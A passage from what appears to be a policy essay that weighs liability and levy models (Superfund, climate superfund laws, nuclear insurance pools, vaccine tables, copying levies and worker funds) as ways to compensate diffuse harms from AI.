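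The Supreme Court accepted this rough calculation, although the appeals court would have made the railways pay for everything. The government had to cover most of the rest. An AI developer could use its logs in the same way to limit its share. But someone would first have to connect the developer with the damage, which the travel magazine's publisher could not do.

Superfund also shows that legal costs can remain high even when no one has to prove fault. Acton and Dixon (1992) found in *Superfund and Transaction Costs* that insurers had spent 88% of their Superfund money on legal and other transaction costs, much of it on disputes over who should pay. A fixed-rate tax leaves much less room for such disputes.

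### Climate laws in court

Vermont and New York adapted this model to climate change in 2024. Both laws charge companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions, without proof of fault, and use the money to prepare for floods and other damage. New York's law would collect $75 billion over 25 years for emissions from 2000 to 2024. Each company would pay in proportion to its share of the emissions counted, much as in market share liability, so a company with 5% would owe $3.75 billion, or $150 million a year.

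Two federal judges have blocked New York's law. On 31 August 2026, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the federal Clean Air Act overrides it and that charging foreign producers would interfere with foreign policy (Drugmand, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*, 2026). She relied on a 2021 decision in which an appeals court treated New York City's claim for damages from oil companies as an attempt to regulate emissions. On 23 September, another judge permanently barred the state from enforcing the law, according to Gravel2Gavel (2026), a law firm's blog. The state is appealing both decisions (*New York appeals climate Superfund rulings*, 2026).

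Vermont's law faces the same arguments and falls under the same appeals court. *As Vermont Defends Its Law to Make Fossil Fuel Firms Pay* (Inside Climate News) reports that opponents sued before the state had worked out its costs. A judge heard the case on 30 March 2026 and promised to rule as soon as possible, but the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Vermont* (2025) lists no decision. The Supreme Court's ruling in the Boulder case could settle the matter for every state. *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm* (Winters, 2026) found lawmakers in five other states who thought the New York rulings had limited relevance to them. Most of these lawmakers still wanted laws of their own.

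A state that wanted to charge AI companies could reduce the risk by taxing use within its borders instead of worldwide activity. In August 2026 a federal judge upheld an Oregon law that makes producers help pay to recycle packaging. The ruling is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that an AI levy would survive, because the judge considered different constitutional objections from those in New York.

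### Three models for an AI fund

The paper *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in autumn 2026, suggests borrowing from Superfund, the vaccine tax or nuclear insurance when several companies supply the data, train the model, adapt it and sell it. Under Superfund, a company that caused 2% of the damage but cannot prove its share was that small may have to pay for all of it, so the paper understates the danger to small companies when it describes each company as liable for its own share.

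American nuclear operators must each buy about $500 million of insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all of them contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which gives a pool of roughly $16 billion. Sharing the cost encourages operators to monitor each other's safety. A similar pool for AI would suit a single disaster better than a slow harm, because operators pay in only after an accident.

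The paper treats pooled funds as an addition to fault-based lawsuits. It also points to a more generous test of causation, used for American nuclear weapons workers who develop cancer. Officials calculate the probability that radiation caused the cancer, and the worker qualifies if the top of the uncertainty range, rather than the best estimate, reaches 50%. This rule helps most when the evidence is poor, because the range is then wide. After the 38,000-person chatbot trial described earlier, the top of Maria's range would be only about 20%, so she would not qualify.

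### Levies for creators and displaced workers

Many European countries add a few euros to the price of phones and blank discs to compensate authors and musicians for private copying. West Germany began this in 1965. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that a country may presume that people who buy such devices for private use will copy with them, so nobody has to prove that they did.

*Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (Senftleben, 2023) proposes a similar levy on companies whose AI output can replace human work. Collecting societies, which already distribute royalties, could spend the money on grants and social support for artists. That could help new novelists whose books came too late for a copyright claim, whereas a fund that paid by past sales would give most of its money to famous authors. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed that developers be allowed to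 train on any work they had lawful access to in return for a share of their revenue, with no right for rights holders to refuse.

Both industry and politicians have proposed measures to help displaced workers. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution. In September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed that AI companies pay into a fund for training and other support. In an October report, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff called for a tax on large companies that replace workers with machines.

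If AI companies earned $200 billion a year, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion. Divided among a million displaced workers, that is $6,000 each, far less than most would have lost. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) estimated that the best tax on robots would be between 1% and 3.7%, because a higher tax would sacrifice too much of the benefit from robots. The best rate for language models could differ, but a modest tax seems unlikely to replace many salaries.

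A fund for workers would also need to decide who had lost a job to AI. For decades, the US government paid for training and income support for workers who had lost jobs to foreign competition. The Labor Department decided eligibility for a whole group of workers at once, and imports had to be an important cause of the job losses but did not have to be the largest. A similar test for AI would be much easier to meet than the but-for test. But taxpayers funded the trade scheme, and Congress let it lapse in 2022.

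### What money cannot repair

Money is a reasonable remedy for crowding out because much of the loss is income, though it cannot give an illustrator back a career she enjoyed. Money can also pay for treating depression, as New Mexico's abatement fund will.

Compensating individuals for epistemic pollution would be pointless, since most readers don't know what they have lost. A levy could instead support fact-checkers, archives and local newspapers. This resembles a Superfund clean-up, except that a false story, unlike polluted soil, spreads, and people may go on believing it after a correction.

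Payments funded by an AI levy could worsen gradual disempowerment by making governments less dependent on their citizens, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. A government that relied on the levy for revenue would depend on a few companies, and its citizens might depend on payments it could cut. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and in 2016 the governor roughly halved it. Alaskans could still vote him out, but an AI levy would not protect the influence of citizens' votes.

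### Setting the rate and writing the list

A flat levy charges careful and careless companies the same rate. The vaccine tax has this fault, because the maker of a safer vaccine against the same disease still pays 75 cents. Japan's sulphur charge did better because a factory could lower its bill by polluting less. Suppose two developers' chatbots each answer 10 billion questions, one with a 1% error rate and the other with 3%. Dividing a $40 million levy by number of answers would charge each developer $20 million. Dividing it by number of errors would charge the first $10 million and the second $30 million, but would require regular audits. A levy can raise money even where nobody can measure the harm, but it cannot then do much to make products safer.

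Politics also affects who gets paid. HRSA acknowledges that conditions go on the vaccine table for "both scientific and policy reasons". The health department added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections in 2017. In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration issued a rule to remove them, and the Biden administration cancelled it before it took effect. A similar list for AI harms would attract lobbying from developers and from every profession that felt threatened. Published evidence, independent experts and fixed review dates would reduce the influence of lobbying but not eliminate it. Courts are better protected from lobbying, but they award no compensation for most diffuse harms.

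The hardest problem is establishing general causation, without which a harm cannot reasonably go on the list. More than 5,000 families asked the vaccine programme to compensate them for autism, which was not on its list. The special masters heard test cases and rejected them in 2009 and 2010 because the evidence did not show that vaccines cause autism. Without that scrutiny, the fund could have paid billions of dollars and helped spread a false belief about vaccines.

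For most diffuse AI harms, the evidence needed to put them on a list of presumed harms does not yet exist. A legislature could therefore start with a small levy that pays only for research, and add harms to the list as results come in. A levy of 0.1% on $200 billion of revenue would raise $200 million a year. That would cover the 250,000-person trial needed to test a chatbot against a strict limit, even at $500 a participant.
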